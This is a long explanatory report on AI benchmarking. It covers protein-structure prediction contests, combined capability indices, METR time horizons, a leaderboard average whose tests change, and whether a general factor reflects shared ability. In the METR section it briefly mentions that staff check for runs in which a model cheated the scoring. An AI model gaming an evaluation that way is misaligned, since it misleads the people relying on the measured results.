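| Target | What it is | Common mistake | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1207-D1 | shortened piece of a bird-virus protein | drew a segment as a long helix, though it folds back into a sheet | cutting the protein changed its shape |
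| T1226-D1 | piece of a turkey-virus protein | drew a flexible loop as a helix | a second real shape, or a poor measurement |
| T1228-D3 and D4 | parts of an enzyme that rearranges DNA | drew bent helices as straight and too long | training data favour regular shapes |
| T1267s1-D1 | part of a bacterial defence complex | pointed a loop the wrong way | the loop's position depends on a neighbouring protein |

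AlphaFold could produce the correct shape for T1207-D1, but only rarely, and teams then had to recognise it. One group generated a great many candidate structures and got the shape right in four of its five submissions. When the organisers later gave every team about 8,000 ready-made candidates for each target, at least one more team picked out the correct shape. Yuan and colleagues call choosing among candidates a persistent weakness of most groups.

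### Complexes, drugs, RNA and moving parts

With most single protein chains solved, CASP added trial categories in 2022 for RNA, small molecules bound to proteins, and molecules with several shapes. It had been scoring complexes of several proteins separately since 2014.

Predictions of protein complexes improved fastest. They are scored as $2pr/(p+r)$, where $p$ is the share of predicted contacts between the proteins that are real and $r$ is the share of real contacts that the program predicted. A program that predicts 100 contacts and gets 80 right, in a complex that has 100, scores 0.8. Scores rose sharply in 2022, when teams adapted AlphaFold to complexes, and reached a median of about 0.8 in 2024. The smaller rise after 2022 may be partly due to easier targets. Nobody has measured the highest achievable score, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues think it is above 0.8.

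The average hides some targets that are still hard to predict. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* rates more than 30% of the targets as highly challenging, especially antibodies bound to the molecules they recognise, and each group got only about a quarter of these right. AlphaFold lacks its usual clues here because an antibody and the molecule it recognises haven't evolved together over millions of years. The most successful team on antibody targets combined AlphaFold with an older physics-based program, but three of the eight targets still had poor scores.

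For small molecules, which include most drugs, older methods were still ahead of deep learning in 2022. Two years later, AlphaFold 3 easily beat every team in the contest. Its median error was just over 1 ångström, close to what Kryshtafovych and colleagues consider a realistic standard for chemists choosing which compound to make next, so about half of its predictions were good enough. However, these cases were relatively easy, because the drug companies that supplied them had been refining compounds for well-known proteins, and related structures were already public. Other research has found that accuracy drops sharply for truly new combinations of protein and compound.

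Chemists also want to know how tightly a molecule binds. The best rank correlation between predicted and measured binding strengths (Kendall's $\tau$) was 0.42. If there are no ties, that means 71% of pairs were in the right order, compared with 50% by chance. The organisers then gave the teams the measured structures and asked them to predict the strengths again, but the predictions didn't improve, so errors in the predicted structures weren't what limited them.

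Predictions of RNA structure hardly improved. Across 42 targets, almost all predictions were poor unless a related structure was available, and deep learning did no better than traditional methods. Programs usually found the standard pairings between RNA's building blocks but missed the irregular ones. For one target, the closest prediction contained none of the six irregular pairs in the measured structure.

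Results for molecules with several shapes were also weak. The assessors counted five partial successes among ten targets. Only one of the five included an accurate structure of a shape nobody had seen before, and distantly related structures were public for that target. None of the 35 submissions for a short flexible link between two parts of a bacterial protein came close to matching both kinds of experimental data.

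CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment* (2026) says that the 2024 results suggest a "performance plateau" and that the organisers chose the new categories to encourage breakthroughs where deep learning has yet to deliver. They gave antibodies and similar immune complexes their own category. They also asked for difficult single proteins, including membrane proteins, although earlier rounds had found no clear weakness there.

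The first reports from CASP17 give rankings but not accuracy. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, write that a team from Nankai University and the supercomputing centre in Tianjin came first in single-chain prediction, immune complexes and complexes overall, among other tasks. The team's software runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects the best candidate. The information came from the supercomputing centre itself, and the rankings do not show whether accuracy has improved, because a team comes first either way.

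### New data and new designs

Extending AlphaFold's success to other kinds of structures took further development. Its method carried over quickly to complexes, which consist of the same amino acids and often contain the same evolutionary hints, but developers still had to train a version for them. Small molecules required a redesigned system, AlphaFold 3, which brought only modest gains on single chains and complexes. Entrants may not have got the most out of AlphaFold 3 in 2024, because they could use it only through a website that allowed 20 jobs a day per account. On RNA, it scored below the best team, which had combined it with a physics-based method.

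Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the failure on RNA is probably due mainly to a shortage of examples. The Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures, holds more than 200,000 entries, mostly proteins, but released only 116 structures containing only RNA in 2024. RNA may also be inherently harder to predict because its parts interact differently from those of proteins. CASP scores can't separate the two explanations, because the categories with little data are also the ones with unfamiliar chemistry.

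An experiment with small molecules comes closer to isolating the effect of data. Inc. Russia, a business news site, reported in September 2026 that five drug companies had jointly trained OpenFold3, an open counterpart of AlphaFold 3, on 20,167 confidential structures. One participant estimated that the public archive has only about 10,000 structures of this kind. The new version was highly accurate for more than half of 1,056 test structures, compared with about a third for the original. It also beat the versions that each company had trained on its own data alone. The work had not been peer-reviewed, and outside researchers can't freely test the model, but a large gain from training the same system on more examples is good evidence that a lack of data had limited its accuracy.

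Researchers are trying to get around the shortage of RNA examples by using computed ones. ITHome's *中国科大发布开源 RNA 序列基础模型 structRFM，成果登上 Nature* (2026) describes a model trained on about 21 million RNA sequences, each with a computed pattern of pairings. Adding its output to a structure-prediction program improved the predicted three-dimensional shapes. Blind tests are needed to show whether it helps with the unfamiliar RNAs that every CASP16 participant failed to predict accurately.

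Future scores will also depend on who keeps working on the problem. Engadget, citing the Financial Times, reported in July 2026 that Google DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team and moved staff to work on its general-purpose Gemini models (*Google shuts down its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold project*). Other groups are still working on structure prediction, but if progress on protein complexes slows, reduced effort will be one possible cause.

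The skills of general-purpose models might also transfer to proteins, without a specialised system. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, OpenAI claims that its latest models match or beat specialised ones on most of the protein tasks it tested, but concedes that they are clearly weak at predicting complete structures. Outside scientists cited in UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets* suspect that some of the results reproduce training data.

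*Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested structure prediction by general-purpose agents that write and run code. According to an automatically generated summary posted with the paper, the agents did reasonably well when they could search databases of known sequences and structures, but their accuracy fell sharply when they couldn't.

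## Joining many saturated tests into one scale

The newest models get nearly identical scores on a saturated test, while a test hard enough to separate them would have given older models scores near zero. No single test can therefore cover many years of progress. Researchers instead join several tests into one scale, using models scored on more than one test to link them.

Suppose two tests both have a slope of 1, with the easy one at difficulty 0 and the hard one at difficulty 4. By the item-response curve, three models of rising ability would get these scores:

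| Ability | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 4 | 98% | 50% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 88% |

The improvement from the second model to the third raises the score by 38 points on the hard test but by less than 2 points on the easy one, so anyone who followed only the easy test would think progress had almost stopped.

Analysts don't know the difficulties in advance, but they can calculate the difference between them from any model that took both tests. The weakest model's log-odds are 2 on the easy test and −2 on the hard one. Its ability contributes equally to both numbers, so subtracting one from the other leaves only the difference in difficulty, which is 4. Analysts can then compare models that never took the same test. If the easy test's difficulty is set to 0, an old model that scored 27% on it has an ability of −1, and a new model that scored 88% on the hard test has an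 ability of 6, so they are 7 units apart.

A shared model is a less reliable link when its score on either test is near 0% or 100%. If the easy test has 500 questions, the strongest model misses only one. A second miss would lower its log-odds by 0.7 and shrink the estimated difference between the tests by the same amount. For the weakest model, one more miss would change the estimate by only 0.02. Linking therefore works best when neighbouring tests are close enough in difficulty for some models to score well away from 0% and 100% on both.

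Real tests also differ in slope, so each new test has two unknowns, its difficulty and its slope. To place it on the scale, analysts need at least two shared models of different ability, and more to average out the noise.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) applies this idea to dozens of benchmarks and gives each model a single score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They assume that the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

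$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is its slope. This is the item-response curve with a whole benchmark in place of a single question. Ho and colleagues used total scores because question-by-question results don't exist for many benchmarks.

Some of their data came from Epoch AI's own tests, which use a consistent set-up. The rest came from outside sources, where the scaffold often differed between models. They excluded models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models link few benchmarks. That left 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. From these scores they estimated about 250 unknowns, one for each model and two for each benchmark.

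The fitting program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts them to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values.

Many sets of numbers would fit equally well. The predicted scores stay the same if you add 10 to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve every slope. To fix the scale, Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense reasoning benchmark, to 0 and its slope to 1. A model with a capability of 0 should therefore score 50% on WinoGrande.

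On this scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77, GPT-4.5 2.09 and GPT-5 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). The ten strongest models were within about 0.2 units of each other, or roughly four months of progress. The fit did not use release dates, so the method did not force capability to rise steadily over time. However, the steadiness still depends on the assumed shape of the curve, as does every claim about equal steps of ability.

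Ho and colleagues drew error bars by shifting one model's capability until the fit became 5% worse. These bars show how tightly the data constrain each estimate, but they aren't 95% confidence intervals. The least certain estimates are the difficulties of new benchmarks that nearly every model fails. With a slope of 1, a model of ability 2 would score 0.2% on a test of difficulty 8 and 0.03% on a test of difficulty 10, a difference too small to detect with a benchmark of ordinary size. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates these difficulties.

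A single number per model predicts scores fairly well, explaining an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% on those with more than 40. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google train for different strengths.

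Epoch AI publishes the index on a different scale. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* lists recent scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken the top places by November 2026. The Russian news item *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that, according to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows growth of 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

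GPT-6 Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 equaled less than two months of progress at 14 points a year. The lead also depended on the field. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's separate index for mathematics, but on the software engineering index it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1 at 167.

### When the links are weak

Suppose one group of models took only older tests and another took only newer ones. Adding any constant to all the second group's capabilities and all its tests' difficulties would leave every predicted score unchanged, so the scores couldn't show how far apart the groups are. The fitting program would still produce an answer because it penalises extreme values, but the estimated gap between the groups would be an artefact of that penalty.

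A weak link between two tests is harder to notice than a missing one. Suppose the hard test, at difficulty 4, consists of programming tasks, and the only models to take both tests have a general ability of 4 but a programming ability of 5. They score 73% on the hard test, where an ordinary model of ability 4 would score 50%, so the fit puts the test's difficulty at 3. When an all-round model of ability 6 later scores 88%, the fit puts its ability at only 5. The trend then understates progress by one unit and shows a slowdown that never happened. If the shared models had been unusually bad at programming, the trend would have shown a false acceleration instead.

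Even with plenty of overlap, a scale can only reflect the fields it covers. Suppose a model has an ability of 6 in mathematics and 2 in everything else. Its fitted capability will be roughly its average ability across the tests, which is about 5.6 if nine of the ten tests are mathematical and about 4 if five are. If its mathematics then levels off while everything else improves from 2 to 4, its fitted capability rises by about 0.2 on the mostly mathematical scale and by about 1 on the evenly split one.

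Ho and colleagues think their collection of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. They add that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without adding any questions. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a related warning from METR that the benchmark index Anthropic uses may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

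Faulty answer keys also distort the estimates, because the fitted curve assumes that a perfect system scores 100%. On SWE-bench Verified, where the ceiling is near 84%, a perfect programmer's log-odds would be only about 1.7. Tests like this lower the estimates for the strongest models, and an index with too many such tests could level off while the models kept improving.

### Human time as the common unit

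METR's time horizon links tests by how long their tasks take a skilled person, so it doesn't need the same models to have taken different tests. If METR knows these times, it can compare two models that attempted entirely different tasks.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses tasks mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks are self-contained, and a program can check the success criteria. METR hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average to attempt most of them, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. It measures a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another four, the task counts as two hours. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or the times from quality checks.

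Each model then attempts each task six times. Staff look for runs in which it cheated the scoring, and METR fits its version of the item-response curve to the results. If the curve has a slope of $a$ and a 50% horizon of $h$, the 80% horizon is

$$t_{80}=h\cdot 4^{-1/a}.$$

With a slope of 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Real curves can be much shallower. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes for Opus 4.5, a record at the time, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, about the same as older models. Those two figures imply a slope of about 0.58. Whether Opus 4.5 was a big advance therefore depended on the success rate used to judge it.

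METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Extending the same curve to 99% would give Opus 4.5 a horizon of about seven seconds. But METR says that measuring it properly would take many more very short tasks, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

METR's results for GPT-5 show that a 50% success rate can come from a mixture of easy and hard tasks. The model had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes in the original measurements. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

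Time horizons and the index from linked benchmarks agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models in METR's data to find a formula that converts capability into a horizon, then checked it on the others:

$$\text{horizon in minutes}=e^{3.69\,C_m-4.58}.$$

Capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. For GPT-5, the formula gives a horizon of about three hours. Progress of 0.55 units a year corresponds to the horizon doubling about every four months. The two measures are not fully independent, because both lean towards technical tasks that a computer can mark.

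### Running out of long tasks

A time horizon has no maximum, but METR can only measure it with the tasks it has. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people 8 hours or less. The January 2026 update, Time Horizon 1.1, raised the total from 170 tasks to 228 and the number that take people at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

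The new tasks also changed earlier estimates. Those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although no model had changed and most of the tasks were the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The revised trend was within the old margin of error, but anyone who quotes a doubling time should say which set of tasks produced it.

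Even the larger set was too easy within weeks. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR staff member, says that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours at least some of the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) reports that the confidence interval for the model's 12-hour horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 didn't fail the longest tasks often enough for anyone to say where its limit is.

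To see how unstable the estimate becomes, suppose a model completes 60% of 16-hour tasks, the longest in the set. With a slope of 0.58, the curve falls to 50% at about 32 hours, which is the model's horizon. If the model completes 70%, the horizon more than doubles, to about 69 hours. In a set of 31 tasks, that is a difference of three tasks. The estimate also depends on the slope, and with a slope of 1 the same success rates would give horizons of 24 and 37 hours.

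In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The time horizon had reached a ceiling similar to an exam's, but the unreliable figures were very large numbers of hours instead of scores bunched near 100%.

### The update of November 2026

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. Its full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR added tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original set. Citing The Information, Faisal writes that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every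 3.6 months.

That rate is between the two METR calculated in January, 4.3 months since 2023 and 2.9 months since 2024. The longer tasks let METR measure models that were too capable for the old tasks, but they make the human times less certain. To time three people on a week-long task, METR would have to pay for at least three weeks of skilled work, and all three people would have to succeed.

The update also covered work that calls for judgement and has no easily checked answer. Faisal reports that models still did worse than people on this work and that none met the required standard. Hong found something similar at Epoch AI, where six models attempted tasks from the institute's own work. None met the standard for an employee, including the two that score highest on the ECI. These results show that the scales leave out something employers care about. We can't tell from them how fast models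 are improving at it, because a model can get much better and still fail a fixed standard.

METR had seen signs of this gap in earlier studies. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when people judged the whole work instead of relying on automatic tests.

### Disputes over the tasks and the human times

Critics have long complained that METR has too few tasks. The Decoder objected that the result for Opus 4.5 covered only 14 samples. The full set had 170 tasks at the time, so the figure must refer to part of it, and 14 is also the number of tasks that took at least 8 hours. Results on a few of those long tasks could have changed the estimate a lot.

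Timothy Lee objects that the tasks are well defined and self-contained, and adding more of the same kind wouldn't change that. At work, people often have to find out what needs doing, deal with colleagues and change their goals along the way, and they may disagree afterwards about whether the result was good. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that evaluators select tidy tasks just by requiring tasks that a machine can mark. He compares METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and concludes that horizons are far shorter in real work.

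OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026, agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. Placing each group at the middle of its range and fitting METR's curve gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. Two groups of tasks are too few for a precise fit, but two hours is far shorter than a working week.

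Some of the gap may come from the unit of measurement. METR's contractors are new to the material, and METR says its times should be read as those of a new hire or a freelancer. OpenAI's researchers know their own systems. If they are ten times faster than contractors, as METR's engineers were on their own code, a task that takes them two hours would take a contractor twenty. Nobody has measured that ratio at OpenAI, and it probably varies a lot from task to task.

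Success rates also vary with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over as the agents improved. If they now delegate harder tasks, the success rates understate progress.

METR's figures could be too low for some work. The METR staff member's essay describes agents that wrote a web browser or a compiler, very well-specified projects that would have taken people weeks or months. The results were imperfect but much better than the measured horizons suggested. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks, so a single horizon for "AI" can't be right for all of them.

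### An average whose tests change

The simplest way to combine tests is to average the scores. The company Artificial Analysis does this in its Intelligence Index, which many AI companies cite. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the nine tests in version 5, and the announcement by Artificial Analysis (2026) gives the best results at its release in October:

| Test | Type of task | Weight | Best result |
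|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | office work that produces files | 15% | Elo rating of 1,812 |
| AutomationBench-AA | automating business software | 5% | 78% |
| GDP.pdf | answering questions from long documents | 5% | 33% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | changes to open-source programs | 15% | 46% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | tasks on a computer's command line | 10% | 67% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | scientific research on the command line | 15% | 63% |
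| CritPt v2, hard subset | research-level physics | 10% | 72% |
| AA-Omniscience | factual knowledge without invented answers | 15% | index of 48 |
| HLE-Diamond | very hard questions from many fields | 10% | 68% |

An average is easy to understand and needs no statistical model, but its value depends on how hard the tests are. In the example at the start of this section, the three models average 50%, 74% and 94% over the two tests. Suppose the designers drop the easy test because it is saturated and add one at difficulty 8. The averages fall to 6%, 26% and 50%, a drop of 44 points for the best model, even though the models haven't changed.

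GPT-6 Astra's score also changed in this way, but by less. It was reportedly 61 when OpenAI launched the model, then 53 on version 4.3 of the index and 57 on version 5. Plotted as a trend, these scores would show a decline and a partial recovery, even though the model had not changed.

For example, the physics test, CritPt v2, has 70 questions, but Artificial Analysis dropped the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on the remaining 40. A model that scored 72% on those 40 and solved the other 30 would get 84% on the full set, so removing the 30 lowers its score by 12 points on the test and 1.2 on the index.

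Dropping easy questions also widens the gaps between models. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61% on the hard subset, 11 points behind GPT-6 Astra. If both models always solve the dropped questions, the gap on the full set would be about 6 points. Wider gaps help people choose between today's leading models, but the remaining questions are less useful for measuring weaker ones. Dropping questions also makes a gap on version 5 not comparable with one on version 4.3. The best open-weight model (one whose developer lets others download it or plans to) went from 3 points behind the leader to 12, and changes in the tests could account for part of that.

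Even on one version, the score depends on how much computing a user pays for. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which cost ten times as much per task.

Alongside version 5, Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index for comparisons over time. It is meant to track capability on one continuous scale, so that a change of tests doesn't look like a change in the models. Any such scale has to link the new tests to the old ones, either by running some older models on the new tests or by estimating how hard the new tests are.

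Subtracting a fixed number of points from every version 5 score wouldn't be enough to make it comparable with version 4.3. Based on GPT-6 Astra alone, that number would be 4. But the gap between the lowest and highest effort settings of Claude Sonnet 5.5 grew from 20 points to 29 between the two versions, so the conversion also has to stretch the scale, by a factor of 1.45. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the gap grew from 10 points to 20, a factor of 2, so no straight-line conversion fits both models.

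By November, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on the Intelligence Index with a score of 65, seven points above October's leader, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. If the tests did not change again between October and November, the two scores can be compared without conversion.

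## Whether skill on old tests carries over to new ones

The ECI describes each model with one number, which works only because models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. This pattern, called a general factor, does not show that skill on old tests will carry over to new ones, because models would also do well on many tests if their developers had prepared them separately for each.

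### How analysts extract a general factor

The raw material is a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. Here is a small invented one:

| Model | Maths | Programming | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| B | 40% | 35% | 50% |
| C | 60% | 70% | 45% |
| D | 80% | 75% | 65% |

Analysts first calculate the correlation between scores on each pair of tests. A correlation of 1 means the scores rise together at a fixed rate, and 0 means one score doesn't help predict the other. In this table, maths correlates at 0.94 with programming and 0.84 with images, and programming correlates at 0.63 with images.

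Next, analysts rescale the tests so that the scores on each have a variance of 1. They then look for the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model, with weights whose squares add up to 1. This sum, called the first principal component, has weights of 0.62, 0.57 and 0.54 here, so it is close to a plain average. Its variance is 2.61 out of a total of 3, so it explains 87% of the variation.

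If all pairs of $k$ tests have the same correlation $r$, the first component's share is

$$\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}.$$

When 12 tests all correlate with each other at 0.79, the first principal component accounts for 81% of the variation in scores. For 12 unrelated tests it accounts for 8%, though chance makes this share somewhat larger in a small sample. Analysts therefore often run the same calculation on random numbers and keep only the components that are larger than those the random numbers produce. Factor analysis, a related method, sets aside the variation specific to each test and analyzes only the variation the tests share.

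For language models, this form of the method goes back to *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024), which credits earlier factor studies by Ilić and by Burnell and others. The 2024 paper used the results of 77 open models on eight tests. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together explained about 97%.

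In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Epoch AI ran a similar analysis on the data behind its index and found that the first component captured about half the variance, with positive weights of similar size on most tests. Three analyses from 2026 found larger shares. Zhu's *One Capability or Many* used a July 2026 snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* also used data from Artificial Analysis. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* used scores gathered from technical reports and outside evaluations.

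| Analysis | Models | Tests | Share of first component or factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | nearly 80% |
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | published in 2023 or later | about 50% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |

For comparison, the first component of a set of human cognitive tests typically explains 40 to 60% of the variance, according to Krakauer. The shares in the table aren't strictly comparable, because even five unrelated tests would give a share of at least 20%. Two of the analyses also use the same data source, so they aren't independent confirmations. Epoch AI's lower figure may reflect its wider range of tests, which includes watching videos and operating a computer.

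Analysts also disagree about how many factors there are. Burnell's study of 29 models found three. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to collections of tests that don't cover every relevant aspect of intelligence. Still, every choice of models and tests in the table produces a large first component.

### Shared ability or separate preparation

Epoch AI describes two worlds in which this could happen. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability has to be developed separately, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

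A simple calculation shows why. Suppose developers prepare separately for each of 12 tests but put more effort into all of them with every new model. Scores then vary because of a trend common to all the tests, with a standard deviation of $\sigma_T$, and because of differences peculiar to each test, with a standard deviation of $\sigma_S$. The correlation between any two tests is

$$r=\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_S^2}.$$

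If the trend has a standard deviation of 10 points and the differences specific to each test have one of 5 points, the correlation is 0.8 and the first component explains 82% of the variation. That is as large as most of the shares in the table, although no skill has carried over from one test to another. If the analysis includes only models released in the same month, for which the trend has a standard deviation of 2 points, the correlation drops to 0.14 and the share to 21%.

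Real data mix models from different years in this way. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of tests. Tests from different categories, such as maths and coding, correlate almost as strongly (0.68) as tests from the same category (0.79). But Epoch AI warns that correlations tend to be higher when tests cover models with a wide range of release dates, because models released many years apart rank the same way on almost any test.

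Zhu tried to remove the trend by adjusting every score for release date, which alone explained about half of the variation in the general factor. After the adjustment, the factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for the drop ran from −5 to 33 percentage points, so the true effect could be anything from nothing to very large. Only one factor still stood out from random noise.

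Even a precise result would have been consistent with both explanations. If newer models do have more of a shared ability, the adjustment removes some of what the analyst is trying to measure. A rich developer can also prepare its models for more tests than a poor one can in the same month, which would produce a general factor even without a trend over time.

Krakauer compared periods instead, using four tests. The first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the next six months, and 64% among four released after that. Krakauer interprets the decline as growing specialisation but concedes that four models are too few to confirm it. Scores on several of the tests were also close to the maximum by then, so the remaining differences between models were mostly noise, which lowers correlations.

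Predicting a model's score on another test doesn't require knowing the cause. For each of four tests of paid or practical work, Zhu hid the results and predicted them from the other eleven tests in the set. A simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%, though this small advantage disappeared with some prediction methods. These are good predictions, but the hidden tests closely resembled some of the other eleven and were popular tests that developers could prepare for.

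Ruan and colleagues found some evidence about the cause by studying base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. Within a family of such models, developers use much the same recipe and vary mainly the size of the model and the amount of text. The first component rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. Adding computing power therefore improved performance on many tests together, as we would expect in the deep world. Ruan and colleagues could also predict GPT-4's performance on multi-step agent tasks from its scores on simpler tests, using a formula fitted only to models weaker than GPT-3.5.

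Epoch AI's second component gives some support to the contingent world. Models score high on it if they are good at agent tasks, such as office work on a computer, but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI's explanation is that Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and that this didn't also make its models exceptional at mathematics. The component was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI calls it weak evidence. Epoch AI gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on specialised training data for particular industries, which would make less sense if skills carried over freely.

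These findings may not conflict. Ruan and colleagues studied models before the stage where developers do most specialised training, so general skill could come from earlier training and uneven skill from that later stage. To separate the two properly, a developer would have to train copies of a model on one kind of task and measure the effect on others, and leaderboards can't replace that experiment. Epoch AI suggests using an unusual test that no developer has prepared for, but outsiders don't know what models have seen in training, so they can't be sure which tests qualify.

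### Chollet on skill and intelligence

The AI researcher François Chollet anticipated much of this dispute in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). In Krakauer's summary, Chollet argued that benchmarks measure skill, not intelligence, because enough training data can make a system skilled even if it has no general capacity to reason. Prior knowledge can also produce skill, as when programmers wrote their own understanding of chess into early engines.

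Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much it practised. Suppose two systems become equally good at an unfamiliar game, one after 50 rounds and the other after 5 million. The first needed far less practice, but that would be little evidence of intelligence if its designers had told it the winning strategy in advance. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs Chollet's benchmarks, accordingly defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can.

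On this view, a general factor could reflect little more than how well developers had prepared each model for the tests. Ilić and Gignac reached a similar conclusion after finding a strong general factor among 591 models. According to Krakauer, they preferred to call it achievement, since they found little evidence that the models could reason about unfamiliar problems. An employer may not care whether skill comes from preparation, because the same work gets done, but the distinction matters for work that nobody has prepared the system to do.

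Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to make it harder for a system to score well just by training on more examples. Each puzzle in the first version shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and one rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The system has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Because every puzzle has a different rule, memorising the answers to old ones shouldn't help.

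Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that learned only from ARC data. After about four hours of training on a single chip, it solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles. It solved about 17% on ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor, so its skill at the first test barely carried over to the second.

This doesn't show how large general-purpose models got their scores. But *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the competition's technical report, concludes that the reasoning of leading models in 2025 was still limited to areas their knowledge covered, and that this had led to new forms of contamination.

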